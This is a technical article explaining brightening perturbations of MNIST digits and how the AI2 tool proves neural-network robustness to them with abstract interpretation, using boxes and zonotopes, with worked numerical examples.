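# Brightening attacks on MNIST digit classifiers and their certification by abstract interpretation

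## Digit classifiers, adversarial images and proofs of robustness

A brightening attack takes an image of a handwritten digit, raises the pixels that are already bright towards full white, and checks whether a program that reads digits changes its answer. Sometimes the answer changes, although a person would still read the same digit. In *AI2*, Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) proved for particular programs and images that no brightening up to a stated limit can change the answer. Their tool, also called AI2, uses abstract interpretation, a theory for proving facts about a program without running it on every input. Understanding such a proof requires knowing what the images are, how the program computes its answer, and what "robust" means.

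### The images

The digits come from MNIST, a public collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. LeCun, Cortes and Burges describe its construction in *The MNIST Database*. Half of the digits came from employees of the US Census Bureau and half from high-school students, and no writer contributed to both the training set and the test set. The original images were pure black and white, but LeCun and his colleagues resized each digit to fit a box of 20×20 pixels using an algorithm that smooths edges, which introduced greys. They then centred each digit by its centre of mass in a field of 28×28 pixels.

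An MNIST image is a list of 784 numbers. The files store each number as one byte, an integer from 0 to 255, where 0 stands for background and 255 for the stroke. LeCun and colleagues think of this as black ink on white paper. Gehr and colleagues, like most people who work with the data, display the numbers as brightness, so the digits appear white on a black background. Researchers usually divide by 255, so that pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white) in steps of about 0.004.

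MNIST has long been too easy to be much use as a test of accuracy. In the list of results that LeCun and colleagues kept, a plain linear classifier gets 12% of the test digits wrong, and a committee of 35 neural networks from 2012 gets 0.23% wrong. Researchers kept using MNIST for work on proofs, where small images are an advantage.

### From pixels to a label

A digit classifier maps an image's 784 pixel values to ten scores, one for each digit. The label is the digit with the highest score. A neural network computes these scores in layers, mostly by alternating two operations.

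An affine map multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, then adds the products and a fixed number called the bias. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), then replaces a negative result with zero. In an example from Gehr and colleagues, the input is (2, 3, 1). A neuron with weights (1, 0, 2) and bias −1 computes 2 + 0 + 2 − 1 = 3, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Another neuron, with weights (1, −1, 0) and bias 0, computes 2 − 3 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0. A fully connected layer is a stack of such neurons that all take the same inputs. Training fixes the weights and biases, and the network is then a function that always returns the same scores for the same image.

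Networks for images often contain convolutional layers, which slide a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and compute a weighted sum at each position. For example, a 2×2 filter might have weights 1, 0, −1, 2 and bias 1. If the top left corner of a 4×4 image holds the values 0, 4, −1, 0, the result there is 0 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. The filter fits in nine positions, so the layer multiplies the image by a matrix with nine rows and sixteen columns and adds the bias. Each row contains the four filter weights in the columns for its patch and zeros elsewhere. Convolution is therefore an affine map, and a proof method that can handle affine maps and ReLU can also handle convolution. The remaining operation, max pooling, shrinks a grid by keeping only the largest value of each block, so a block with 0, 1, 2 and −4 becomes 2.

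ReLU either keeps a value or replaces it with zero, and max pooling keeps the largest entry in each window, so which values are kept depends on the input. As long as those selections stay the same, the entire network is a single affine map. When a change to the image alters one of them, a different affine map applies. The network is therefore piecewise affine, and most of the difficulty in proving anything about it comes from the number of pieces.

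One more quantity will be needed throughout. The margin of an image is the score of the expected label minus the highest score of any other label. In symbols, with f_i(x) for the score of digit i on image x and y for the expected digit:

margin(x) = f_y(x) − max over i ≠ y of f_i(x)

Suppose a network gives an image of an 8 the score 7.1 for "8", 5.9 for "3", and less for everything else. The margin is 1.2. It is positive exactly when the expected label wins outright. (Many networks convert their scores into probabilities at the end, by a function with the name softmax. This keeps their order, and so the label, as it was.)

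### Adversarial examples and local robustness

A classifier with high accuracy on test images can still misclassify images very close to them. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) defines an adversarial example as an input with small, carefully designed changes that lead to misclassification. In a typical case, Gehr and colleagues applied the fast gradient sign method, which adds a pattern of noise scaled by a number ε, to an image of a 0. At ε = 0.3, an ordinary network classified the image as a 9. Brightening is another such attack, with a different rule for which pixels change and in what direction.

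A proof that no adversarial image exists must first specify which changes to an image are considered. Gehr and colleagues do this with a set of images, called a region, and a label. The network is locally robust on the region if it assigns that label to every image in it. In practice, the region surrounds a given image, and the label is that image's label.

This definition is local, so a proof about one particular 8 covers only the neighbourhood of that 8. Robustness also does not imply correctness, because it only requires the network to give the same label throughout the region. A network that misreads a badly written 4 as a 9 across the whole region is robust there with respect to the label 9.

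The commonest region is the L∞ ball. For an image x and a radius ε it contains every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε:

B(x, ε) = { x′ : |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε for every pixel i }

At ε = 0.1, each of the 784 pixels may move up or down independently by as much as 25 of the stored grey levels. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives the example of a small white dot added to the black background next to a 7. A person still sees a 7, but a pixel has gone from 0 to 1, so the L∞ distance is 1, and a ball of radius 1 also contains the all-black and all-white images. The L∞ ball therefore models faint changes across the whole picture reasonably well, but it is a poor model of strong changes in a small spot. The brightening region is a different set, since only bright pixels may change and they may only get brighter, but local robustness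 is defined the same way on it.

### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Local robustness depends on a single number, the smallest margin m anywhere in the region. If m is positive, the network is locally robust. Otherwise, the region contains a counterexample, an image on which the expected label does not score higher than every other label.

Running the network on an image from the region gives an upper bound on m, because m cannot be larger than the margin observed on that image. If that margin is zero or negative, m must also be zero or negative, and anyone can verify this by running the network once on the same image. If the margin is positive, m may still be positive, zero or negative.

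Testing every perturbed image is infeasible. Gehr and colleagues consider an image of an 8 in which 84 pixels are brighter than 1 − 0.085 and may each take any value up to full white. With pixels stored as 64-bit numbers, they count more than 10^1154 brightened images. Coarser storage does not generally make exhaustive testing feasible. With 256 levels per pixel, an L∞ ball with ε = 0.1 allows each pixel at least 26 levels, so it contains at least 26^784 images, or more than 10^1109.

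Random sampling can fail simply because counterexamples are rare. If they make up a share p of the region, N independent random samples all miss them with probability (1 − p)^N. This probability is 99.9% for a share of one in a billion and a million samples. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) states the argument as a proposition that, for some networks, the property is false but an attack of this kind reports "safe" with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

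Projected gradient descent, the standard attack, moves the image step by step in the direction that increases the network's error, and pulls it back whenever it leaves the region. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) showed in *SoundnessBench* that even this guided search can miss counterexamples. They trained 26 small networks on synthetic data. For ten inputs per network, they picked a point close to the edge of the L∞ ball and trained the network to misclassify that point while classifying the rest of the ball correctly. They then attacked the networks using projected gradient descent, with 1,000 random starts and 5,000 steps, and AutoAttack, a standard bundle of several attacks. The attacks missed 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples. In the two networks where they measured it, with balls of radius 0.5 and 0.2, the planted points lay on average less than 0.001 from the nearest correctly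 classified input.

This rate cannot be carried over to ordinary digit classifiers, because Zhou and colleagues trained their networks specifically for this outcome, on inputs of at most 75 numbers. But it does show that adversarial examples can exist even when a strong attack finds none.

### Proved, refuted, undecided

A verifier computes a lower bound ℓ on m, together with a proof that no image in the region has a margin smaller than ℓ. If ℓ is positive, so is m, and the proof is a certificate of local robustness for that network on that region. Abstract interpretation is one way to get such a bound. It computes a simple shape that contains every output the region can produce, and possibly others.

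A verifier is sound if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) treats soundness as a requirement on every formal method, and a certificate would seem to be of little use without it. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property and refutes every false one. Completeness is easier to do without. Urban and Miné point out that Rice's theorem rules out a program verifier that is automatic, applies to every program and always decides correctly, so each tool has to give up at least one of these.

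ReLU networks are easier to verify than programs in general because they consist of finitely many affine pieces, which one could in principle examine one by one. But if s of the ReLUs can be either active or inactive within the region, there may be as many as 2^s pieces, or about 10^15 for s = 50. Kaulen and colleagues note that computing the smallest margin exactly is NP-hard, so no known exact algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. Complete verifiers for ReLU networks do exist, but they are only guaranteed to reach an answer given enough time, which may be impractically long.

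A verifier may prove the property, refute it with a counterexample, or stop without an answer because time ran out or its bound was too loose. *E-Globe* (2026) describes a verifier that tightens upper and lower bounds on the smallest margin. It stops early if the upper bound turns negative, which refutes the property, or if the lower bound turns positive, which proves it.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports the scoring rules of the annual competition for such tools. A correct proof or a correct counterexample earns 10 points, no answer earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. When two tools disagree, the organisers side with the one that reports a violation only if running the network on its counterexample confirms the violation.

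A network may be robust even when a verifier fails to prove it. Albarghouthi gives an example with two labels. Suppose a verifier has bounded the score of label 1 between 0.1 and 0.2 and the score of label 2 between 0.3 and 0.4. Label 2 scores higher everywhere in the region, so the proof succeeds. Now suppose the interval for label 2 is 0.15 to 0.4 instead. The intervals overlap, the guaranteed margin is 0.15 − 0.2 = −0.05, and the proof fails. Yet there may be no image on which label 1 scores 0.2 while label 2 scores 0.15, because the intervals can allow combinations of scores that the network never produces. One cannot tell from the intervals alone whether such an image exists. *FAME* (2026) calls this a "don't know" state and gives it as the reason why abstract interpretation on its own is incomplete. Some tools get around the problem by splitting the region or the ReLU cases and bounding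 each part separately, which takes longer.

Complete verifiers can also leave queries undecided when they run under a time limit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) limited each query to 45 seconds of search, and about 1% of the MNIST queries in its main results timed out.

The robustness percentages in the literature depend on the verifier and the attack as well as the network. Suppose a sound verifier proves 70 of 100 images robust, and an attack finds counterexamples for 10 of the others. The network is then robust on between 70 and 90 of the images. A better verifier may raise the lower bound, and a better attack may reduce the upper bound, even if the network stays the same.

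## The brightening perturbation, defined pixel by pixel

Gehr and colleagues took the idea of brightening from *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), an earlier testing tool that searches for lighting changes that make image classifiers go wrong. In one example, a steering network correctly turned left on a picture of a road, but turned right, into a guardrail, on a slightly darker version. But the two groups change different pixels, which affects what a certificate for brightening can rule out.

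### The lighting test in DeepXplore

DeepXplore compares several networks, so nobody has to label the images it creates. It starts from a seed image that all the networks label c. It then picks one network at random and changes the image step by step to lower that network's probability for c while keeping the other networks' probabilities for c high. The search ends when the networks disagree. At least one network must then have changed its answer, so that network is not locally robust on any region that contains both the seed and the new image.

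Write F_k(x)[c] for the probability that network k gives to label c, and j for the network picked at random. The search tries to increase

obj(x) = (sum over k ≠ j of F_k(x)[c]) − λ₁ · F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ · f_n(x)

Here f_n(x) is the output of a neuron that no earlier test image has activated. Pei and colleagues include it to steer the search toward activating parts of the networks that ordinary test images do not. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ balance the terms, with λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.1 for MNIST.

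The gradient G of this function has one entry per pixel, the rate at which the objective rises as that pixel gets brighter. Plain gradient ascent adds a multiple of G to the image, so each pixel changes by a different amount and the result may not resemble a change in lighting. Pei and colleagues therefore alter the gradient before each step. Under their lighting constraint, all pixel values rise or fall by the same amount. The mean of G determines the direction, because raising all 784 pixels by a small amount t changes the objective by about 784 · t · mean(G).

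Any number of such steps add up to a single shift b, the same for the whole image:

x′_i = x_i + b for every pixel i

The search therefore varies only b, moving along a line until some pixel reaches the end of its range. The shift applies to the black background as well as to the stroke. Pei and colleagues require pixel values to stay between 0 and 255. If b is 30 and the program cuts values off at 255, the background becomes a dark grey of level 30 and the white parts of the stroke stay at 255, so brightening an MNIST digit this way mostly lightens its background. With a negative b, the background stays at 0 and the stroke fades.

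Pei and colleagues started from 2,000 MNIST test images and, using only the lighting constraint, found 1,073, 1,968 and 827 images that caused disagreement for three small convolutional networks. All three networks classify more than 98% of ordinary test digits correctly. The published algorithm keeps shifting the image until the networks disagree, with no cap on b except the valid pixel range, so these counts do not measure how small a lighting change can cause disagreement.

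### The region S(x, δ)

Gehr and colleagues define their region for an image x with pixel values between 0 and 1 and a brightening bound δ, also between 0 and 1:

S(x, δ) = { x′ : for every pixel i, either 1 − δ ≤ x_i ≤ x′_i ≤ 1, or x′_i = x_i }

A pixel can change only if its original value is at least 1 − δ, in which case it may take any value from its original one up to 1. Eligible pixels change independently, so one may become fully white while its neighbour keeps its original value.

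The paper's example is an image of three pixels, x = (0.6, 0.85, 0.9), with δ = 0.2. The threshold is 1 − δ = 0.8, so the first pixel must stay at 0.6, the second may take any value in [0.85, 1], and the third any value in [0.9, 1]. The region is a 0.15 by 0.1 rectangle in three-dimensional space, with the original image at one corner and (0.6, 1, 1) at the opposite corner. The image (0.6, 0.8, 0.9) lies outside the region because its second pixel is darker than the original. The image (0.65, 0.85, 0.9) is also outside because it brightens the first pixel, which was below the threshold.

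Unlike the radius of an L∞ ball, the bound δ determines only which pixels can change. An eligible pixel can rise to 1, and a larger δ does not widen its range. In the example, lowering δ from 0.2 to 0.12 moves the threshold to 0.88. The third pixel can still take any value in [0.9, 1], but the second is now fixed. The region changes only when the threshold passes a value that occurs in the image. Increasing δ never removes an image from the region, so a certificate at 0.085 also covers every smaller bound for the same image and network.

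### One attacked image or the whole region

Gehr and colleagues use the term "brightening attack" in two senses. In their introduction, the attack sets every pixel above the threshold to full white. This produces one image, so running the network once shows whether the attack succeeds. Their proofs concern the whole region S(x, δ), which has the fully brightened image as one corner.

A network can label both the original and the fully brightened image correctly and still fail in between. Suppose two pixels both have the value 0.9, δ is 0.1, and the margin is

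0.05 − (x′_1 − 0.9) + (x′_2 − 0.9)

The margin is 0.05 on the original image and stays at 0.05 when both pixels turn white, because the two changes cancel. When only the first pixel turns white, the margin falls to −0.05 and the label is wrong. In a purely affine classifier like this one, the worst image is easy to find by brightening exactly the pixels whose weight in the margin is negative.

ReLUs remove this shortcut. Take one eligible pixel with original value 0.9 and the margin

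ReLU(x′_1 − 0.95) + ReLU(0.95 − x′_1) − 0.01

The margin is 0.04 when the pixel is 0.9 or 1, but at 0.95 both ReLUs return zero and the margin is −0.01. The only counterexamples here have the pixel partly brightened, so testing every combination of "unchanged" and "fully white" would miss them.

Gehr and colleagues brighten an image of an 8 at δ = 0.085, where 84 pixels are eligible to change. Leaving each of these pixels unchanged or turning it white gives up to 2^84 images, about 2 × 10^25. Their count of more than 10^1154 is much higher largely because 64-bit arithmetic allows so many intermediate brightness values. If the pixels could take only the 256 grey levels of the MNIST files, each would have at most 22 choices, and there would be fewer than 10^113 images. AI2 proved in a single abstract run that a convolutional network classifies all of the brightened images as an 8.

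### Is the property stronger than DeepXplore's?

Gehr and colleagues describe their robustness properties as stronger than those in *DeepXplore* because each pixel brightens independently. They consider this useful when only part of an image brightens, for instance because of a shadow.

One robustness property is stronger than another if it implies the other. For a given image and label, this certainly holds if the first property's region contains the second's. S(x, δ) contains the fully brightened image and every image in which all eligible pixels rise by the same amount. The claim is therefore correct if brightening means changing only the bright pixels.

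S(x, δ) does not match the lighting constraint that Pei and colleagues describe, because their shift also moves the dark pixels, which S(x, δ) keeps fixed. For example, if the image is (0, 0.5, 0.95) and δ = 0.1, a uniform shift of 0.05 gives (0.05, 0.55, 1). Only the third pixel can move in S(x, δ), so the shifted image lies outside the region and a certificate for the region does not apply to it. The same is true of any shift that darkens the image. A network that is sensitive to a slightly grey background could therefore be provably robust to brightening and still fail the DeepXplore test.

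Robustness to uniform shifts does not imply robustness on S(x, δ) either. In the example with two pixels at 0.9, shifting both pixels equally never changes the margin, but whitening only the first, which S(x, δ) allows, makes it negative.

Increasing δ closes the gap only at δ = 1, because a black pixel has the value 0 and becomes eligible only when 1 − δ ≤ 0. At that bound the region contains every image that is at least as bright as x in every pixel, including all upward shifts. It also contains the all-white image, whatever digit x shows. A network that is robust at δ = 1 on two different digits must therefore give both of them the label it gives the all-white image, so it misclassifies at least one of them. For any useful δ, the black pixels remain unchanged.

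### The six bounds in grey levels

In their experiments, Gehr and colleagues use six values of δ, from 0.001 to 0.085. The following conversion to the grey levels of the MNIST files is not from their paper and assumes the usual division by 255. A pixel of grey level g is eligible if g ≥ 255 · (1 − δ). At δ = 0.025, for example, the threshold is 248.625, so the lowest eligible level is 249, and a pixel at that level can rise by 6.

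| δ | 255 · (1 − δ) | Lowest eligible grey level | Largest possible rise, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 254.745 | 255 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 253.725 | 254 | 1 |
| 0.025 | 248.625 | 249 | 6 |
| 0.045 | 243.525 | 244 | 11 |
| 0.065 | 238.425 | 239 | 16 |
| 0.085 | 233.325 | 234 | 21 |

At δ = 0.001 the only eligible pixels are already fully white and cannot rise, so the region contains only the original image. Gehr and colleagues check whether every image in the region gets the label that the network gives to x. This holds at this bound for any network, as long as no two scores tie for first place. They report that AI2 proved all properties at 0.001 for both of their convolutional networks, but one ordinary run of the network settles each of those cases. They test ten images per dataset at six bounds each, so ten of the sixty MNIST properties are trivial in this way.

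The next bound, δ = 0.005, is only slightly more demanding. Only a pixel at 254 can change, and it can rise by at most one level. A digit with no pixel at 254 again has a region of one image. If a digit has such pixels, its region contains infinitely many images, because each of those pixels may take any real value between 254/255 and 1, but no person could see the difference.

Even at 0.085, the largest rise is 21 levels out of 255, so the region describes a slight whitening of pixels that were already nearly white. The number of affected pixels varies by digit. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) reports averages over 100 MNIST images of 15 pixels at level 250 or above, 21 at 245 or above, and 25 at 240 or above. Its experiment darkens these pixels but still uses the name "brightening attack", as does *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional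 Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025). The 8 with 84 eligible pixels has a slightly lower threshold of 234, but it still seems to have an unusually large area of near-white stroke.

### Brightening and the L∞ ball

Every image in S(x, δ) also lies in the L∞ ball of radius δ around x. To see this, take any x′ in S(x, δ) and any pixel i. If the pixel has not changed, the difference is 0. If it has changed, the definition requires x_i ≥ 1 − δ and x_i ≤ x′_i ≤ 1, and therefore

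0 ≤ x′_i − x_i ≤ 1 − (1 − δ) = δ

A brightened image differs from x by at most δ at every pixel, so it lies in B(x, δ). Many verifiers trim this ball to valid pixel values between 0 and 1. The trimmed ball still contains every brightened image, because brightening never moves a pixel outside that range.

A certificate for the ball therefore also certifies brightening for the same network, image and label. If a verifier proves a digit robust on the L∞ ball of radius 0.1, all six brightening properties for that digit follow. A brightened image that fools the network also shows that the network is not robust on the ball.

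A brightening certificate does not extend to the ball. For example, a classifier might have margin 0.05 − x′_1, where x′_1 is the perturbed value of the first pixel, which belongs to the black background. With δ = 0.1, brightening leaves this pixel at 0, so the margin is 0.05 on the whole brightening region and the network is robust there. The ball of radius 0.1 also contains images in which this pixel is 0.1, where the margin is −0.05.

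The L∞ ball of radius 0.085 is also far larger. Counted in grey levels, it contains at least 22^784 images, or more than 10^1052, while the brightening region of the 8 contains fewer than 10^113. A verifier may well succeed on the brightening region and fail on the ball, so the percentage of digits proved robust to brightening at 0.085 is not comparable with the percentage proved robust over the L∞ ball at 0.085.

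### The same region in other notation

Some papers give the threshold directly. Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization and Abstraction*, call it τ and define the region as

I = { x′ : for every pixel i, either x_i ≥ τ and x_i ≤ x′_i ≤ 1, or x′_i = x_i }

With τ = 1 − δ, this is exactly S(x, δ), so a threshold of 0.915 corresponds to a bound of 0.085. Raising τ, like lowering δ, admits fewer pixels and gives a smaller region. Anderson and colleagues explain the formula as requiring a pixel to be greater than τ, but the formula also admits a pixel equal to τ. For stored grey levels, this difference matters only if 255 · τ is a whole number, which it is not for any threshold in the table.

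IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library, has a short version of the same test in a notebook, *Certification of Robustness using Intervals*. The code builds two copies of each test image, one with the lowest value each pixel may take and one with the highest. The lower copy is the image itself. In the upper copy, every pixel above 1 − 0.005 becomes 1 and the rest stay as they are. The strict inequality makes no difference here because no grey level divided by 255 equals 0.995, so the result is S(x, 0.005). According to the table, only pixels at 254 can change, and only by one level.

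The notebook applies this test right after one on an L∞ ball of radius 0.01, in which each pixel may move by two whole grey levels in either direction. According to a comment in the code, the share of images certified for the ball is very low. Brightening then serves as an example of a smaller region on which the same method may do better. It cannot do worse, because S(x, 0.005) lies inside the ball and interval arithmetic never gives a wider result for a narrower input.

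The notebook also compares the network's output with the correct digit, so its score is certified accuracy, the share of test images that are both classified correctly and proved robust. The percentages that Gehr and colleagues report can also include digits that the network misclassifies.

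## How abstract interpretation encloses every brightened image

At δ = 0.2, the brightening region of the three-pixel image (0.6, 0.85, 0.9) is a rectangle in which the second pixel ranges over [0.85, 1] and the third over [0.9, 1]. Abstract interpretation covers every image in this rectangle with one calculation on a description of the rectangle. Cousot and Cousot (1977) introduced the theory in *Abstract interpretation* for ordinary computer programs, unifying methods of program analysis that had seemed unrelated.

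### From single images to shapes

Arithmetic with signs shows the basic idea of abstract interpretation. If x is positive and y is negative, then x·y is negative. The sum x + y may be positive, negative or zero, so the result must be "any sign". Each calculation covers every pair of numbers with the given signs, so its result is always correct but sometimes uninformative.

For neural networks, geometric shapes take the place of signs. Let f be a function from m numbers to n numbers, such as one layer or a whole network. Its concrete transformer T_f turns a set of inputs X into the set of all their outputs:

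T_f(X) = { f(x) : x ∈ X }

If f is a digit classifier and X is a brightening region, T_f(X) contains every list of ten scores that a brightened image can produce. Knowing this set would be enough to determine whether the network is robust, but it is usually far too complicated to compute.

An abstract domain is a family of simpler shapes that a computer can store and manipulate. The abstraction function α takes a set of points and returns a shape that encloses it. The concretization function γ takes a shape and returns the set of all points inside it. Going from a set to a shape and back may add points but never loses any, so X ⊆ γ(α(X)). Gehr and colleagues use the four points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2) as an example. If the shapes are boxes, α returns the box 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2, 1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 3. Applying γ to this box gives every point in the square, including points such as (0, 3) that were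 not in the original set.

An abstract transformer T#_f does for shapes what f does for points. It takes a shape that encloses the inputs and returns a shape for the outputs. It is sound if, for every shape s,

T_f(γ(s)) ⊆ γ(T#_f(s))

The output shape must contain f(x) for every point x in the input shape, but it may also contain points that f never produces.

Soundness carries over from single layers to entire networks. Suppose a network applies f first and then g, and both have sound abstract transformers. Then

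T_g(T_f(γ(s))) ⊆ T_g(γ(T#_f(s))) ⊆ γ(T#_g(T#_f(s)))

The first inclusion holds because T#_f is sound and because adding inputs to a set can only add outputs. The second holds because T#_g is sound. The same argument works for every later layer. Gehr and colleagues write each layer of a network as a series of affine maps and case distinctions, and prove that their transformers are sound for every such function.

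Now let N be the network, X the region, and C the set of all score lists in which the expected label wins. The network is locally robust on X if

γ(T#_N(α(X))) ⊆ C

because the set on the left contains every score list that an image in X can produce. If the inclusion fails, the property remains undecided.

A program with a loop can pass through infinitely many states, and Cousot and Cousot devote part of their paper to approximating the result in finitely many steps. The digit classifiers here have no loops, so the analysis goes through each layer once, from the pixels to the scores.

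### Boxes, zonotopes and polyhedra

A box gives each value its own interval. A zonotope gives each value an affine form, which is a centre plus weighted noise symbols:

v = c₀ + c₁·e₁ + c₂·e₂ + … + c_m·e_m, with every e between −1 and 1

The smallest value of v is c₀ minus the sum of the absolute values of the other coefficients, and the largest is c₀ plus that sum. *A Zonotopic Framework for Functional Abstractions* (Goubault and Putot, 2009) describes each noise symbol as an independent part of the uncertainty about a value. Two values that share a symbol are correlated. For example, the pair (2 + e₁, 2 + e₂) covers the square in which both values range from 1 to 3. The pair (2 + e₁, 2 + e₁) has the same two intervals but covers only the diagonal from (1, 1) to (3, 3), because its two values are always equal.

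A polyhedron is any shape that a set of linear inequalities can describe. Every box is a zonotope, and every zonotope is a polyhedron, so each family can enclose a set at least as tightly as the one before it. When Gehr and colleagues enclose their four points in each shape, the box contains nine points with whole-number coordinates, the zonotope seven, and the polyhedron five.

The extra points can spoil a proof. On the four original points, the value y = 2x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 2. Suppose we want to prove that y is at least −2. The box allows x₁ = 0 together with x₂ = 3, so it gives the interval [−3, 3] and the proof fails. The zonotope is

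x₁ = 1 + 0.5·e₁ + 0.5·e₂
x₂ = 2 + 0.5·e₁ + 0.5·e₃

and therefore y = 0.5·e₁ + e₂ − 0.5·e₃, which lies in [−2, 2]. This is just enough for the proof. One of the polyhedron's inequalities is x₂ ≤ 2x₁ + 1, which gives y ≥ −1, the exact minimum.

More precise shapes take more computation. A box needs two numbers per neuron. A zonotope needs a centre and one coefficient for each noise symbol, and finding a value's range takes only addition. Albarghouthi points out that finding the range of even one value in a polyhedron means solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints. Gehr and colleagues left polyhedra out of their results because the analysis took several days on their smallest networks.

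### Enclosing the brightened images exactly

A brightening region is exactly a box, with the interval [x_i, 1] for an eligible pixel and [x_i, x_i] for any other.

The region is also exactly a zonotope, with one noise symbol per eligible pixel:

x′_i = (1 + x_i)/2 + ((1 − x_i)/2)·e_i

At e_i = −1 the pixel has its original value x_i, and at e_i = 1 it is fully white. For pixels that cannot change, the form is just the constant x_i. The rectangle from the beginning of this section becomes

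p₂ = 0.925 + 0.075·e₂
p₃ = 0.95 + 0.05·e₃

Enclosing every brightened version of the 8 with 84 eligible pixels takes at most 84 noise symbols. An L∞ ball around the same image takes 784, one per pixel, unless the verifier trims the ball and this leaves some pixels fixed.

Neither shape adds any images at this stage, so any loss of precision comes from the layers. Boxes do not have this advantage on every region. Suppose all the eligible pixels brighten together, each covering the same fraction of its distance to full white. A zonotope can describe this with one shared symbol:

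p₂ = 0.925 + 0.075·e, p₃ = 0.95 + 0.05·e

These images form a line segment from (0.85, 0.9) to (1, 1). The smallest box around the segment is the entire rectangle, so a box analysis must include independent brightening even if only joint brightening matters. Gehr and colleagues used line-shaped zonotopes like this one for another attack, the fast gradient sign method.

### A classifier with two hidden neurons

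A small made-up classifier shows what each rule does to the rectangle. It ignores the first pixel, computes two hidden values a and h, and returns scores for two labels, A and B:

a = ReLU(p₂ + p₃ − 1)
h = ReLU(p₂ − p₃)
A = a
B = 0.8a + 0.5h

On the original image, a = 0.75 and h = 0, so label A has a higher score than label B, 0.75 to 0.6. The margin is A − B = 0.2a − 0.5h.

With only two pixels, we can find the smallest margin by hand. If p₂ ≤ p₃, then h = 0 and the margin is 0.2a, which is at least 0.15. If p₂ > p₃, the margin is −0.3p₂ + 0.7p₃ − 0.2. This is smallest when p₂ is as bright as possible (p₂ = 1) and p₃ is as dark as possible (p₃ = 0.9), where it equals 0.13. The classifier is therefore robust, and a good enclosure should be able to prove it. Real networks have too many affine pieces for this method.

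### Affine layers

To apply an affine map to a zonotope, apply the weights to the centres and to the coefficients of each noise symbol, and add the bias to the centre. The inputs to the two ReLUs are

p₂ + p₃ − 1 = 0.875 + 0.075·e₂ + 0.05·e₃
p₂ − p₃ = −0.025 + 0.075·e₂ − 0.05·e₃

The result is still exact. Each choice of e₂ and e₃ still corresponds to one brightened image and gives the values the layer computes for it. The same rule applies to convolutions.

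For a box, the analysis uses interval arithmetic. The lower end of each output combines the lower ends of inputs with positive weights and the upper ends of inputs with negative weights. The upper end does the reverse. The results here are

p₂ + p₃ − 1 ∈ [0.75, 1]
p₂ − p₃ ∈ [−0.15, 0.1]

Each interval is exact, but together they allow pairs of values that no image produces. For example, the first value is 1 only if both pixels are white, which makes the second value 0, but the box also contains the point (1, 0.1). The true set of pairs is a parallelogram of area 0.03, while the box has area 0.0625.

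Such losses of precision grow from layer to layer. *Static Analysis of Neural Networks* (Urban, 2020) gives an example with two inputs, s and t, each between 0 and 1. The first layer computes s + t + 4, which lies in [4, 6], and 0.5s + 0.5t + 3, which lies in [3, 4]. Both values are positive, so the ReLUs change nothing. The second layer subtracts the second value from the first. The true difference is 0.5s + 0.5t + 1, which lies in [1, 2], but interval arithmetic gives [0, 3]. One layer later, a neuron whose input actually ranges over [−1, 1] has the interval [−4, 4], and the final comparison of scores fails.

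A zonotope avoids this loss because the contributions of s and t partly cancel when the forms are subtracted. Albarghouthi gives the extreme case of a network that adds x and −x. For x in [0, 1], the coefficients cancel completely and the zonotope gives exactly 0, while a box gives [−1, 1].

### ReLU by splitting and joining

AI2 treats the ReLUs of a layer one at a time. If the input to a ReLU is never negative in the enclosure, the value passes through unchanged. If it is never positive, the output is 0. Both rules are exact. In the example, the input to a lies in [0.75, 1], so a keeps its form:

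a = 0.875 + 0.075·e₂ + 0.05·e₃

The input to h lies in [−0.15, 0.1], so it can be negative or positive. Verification researchers call such a ReLU unstable. AI2 splits the enclosure into a part with non-negative inputs and a part with negative inputs, applies the matching affine map to each part, and then encloses both results in one shape.

The splitting step uses meet, an operation that encloses the part of a shape satisfying a linear condition. The part of a zonotope left after cutting it with a straight line is usually not a zonotope. Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot (2010), in *A Logical Product Approach to Zonotope Intersection*, point out that there is also no best zonotope enclosing such an intersection. Their solution, which Gehr and colleagues cite, keeps the affine forms and narrows the ranges of the noise symbols.

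For the non-negative part, the condition is 0.075·e₂ − 0.05·e₃ ≥ 0.025. Even with e₃ at −1, this requires e₂ ≥ −1/3, so the range of e₂ shrinks to [−1/3, 1] and p₂ is at least 0.9. This bound is p₃'s lowest value, and p₂ cannot match or exceed p₃ below it. The range of e₃ stays the same. In the negative part, neither range can shrink.

On the non-negative part, ReLU changes nothing, so

h = −0.025 + 0.075·e₂ − 0.05·e₃, with e₂ in [−1/3, 1]

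This form can still be as low as −0.1, at e₂ = −1/3 and e₃ = 1, because narrowing the two ranges separately does not enforce the condition exactly. On the negative part, h = 0.

The third step, called join, encloses the two parts in a single zonotope. There is no uniquely smallest choice here either. Under the rule of Ghorbal and colleagues, the joined form can keep a noise symbol if its coefficients in both forms have the same sign. It then takes the smaller coefficient, provided the ranges meet certain conditions, and a new symbol covers the rest. The form for a is the same in both parts and survives. One of the two forms for h is just 0, so there is nothing to keep. The join returns

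h = 0.1·e′

where e′ is a new noise symbol. This encloses every possible h, but it has two defects. It allows h to be as low as −0.1, although a ReLU never returns a negative number. It also contains neither e₂ nor e₃, so the relation between h and the pixels is gone. Gehr and colleagues' own worked example has the first defect: one of its outputs comes from a ReLU, yet the final zonotope is too loose to prove that this output is non-negative.

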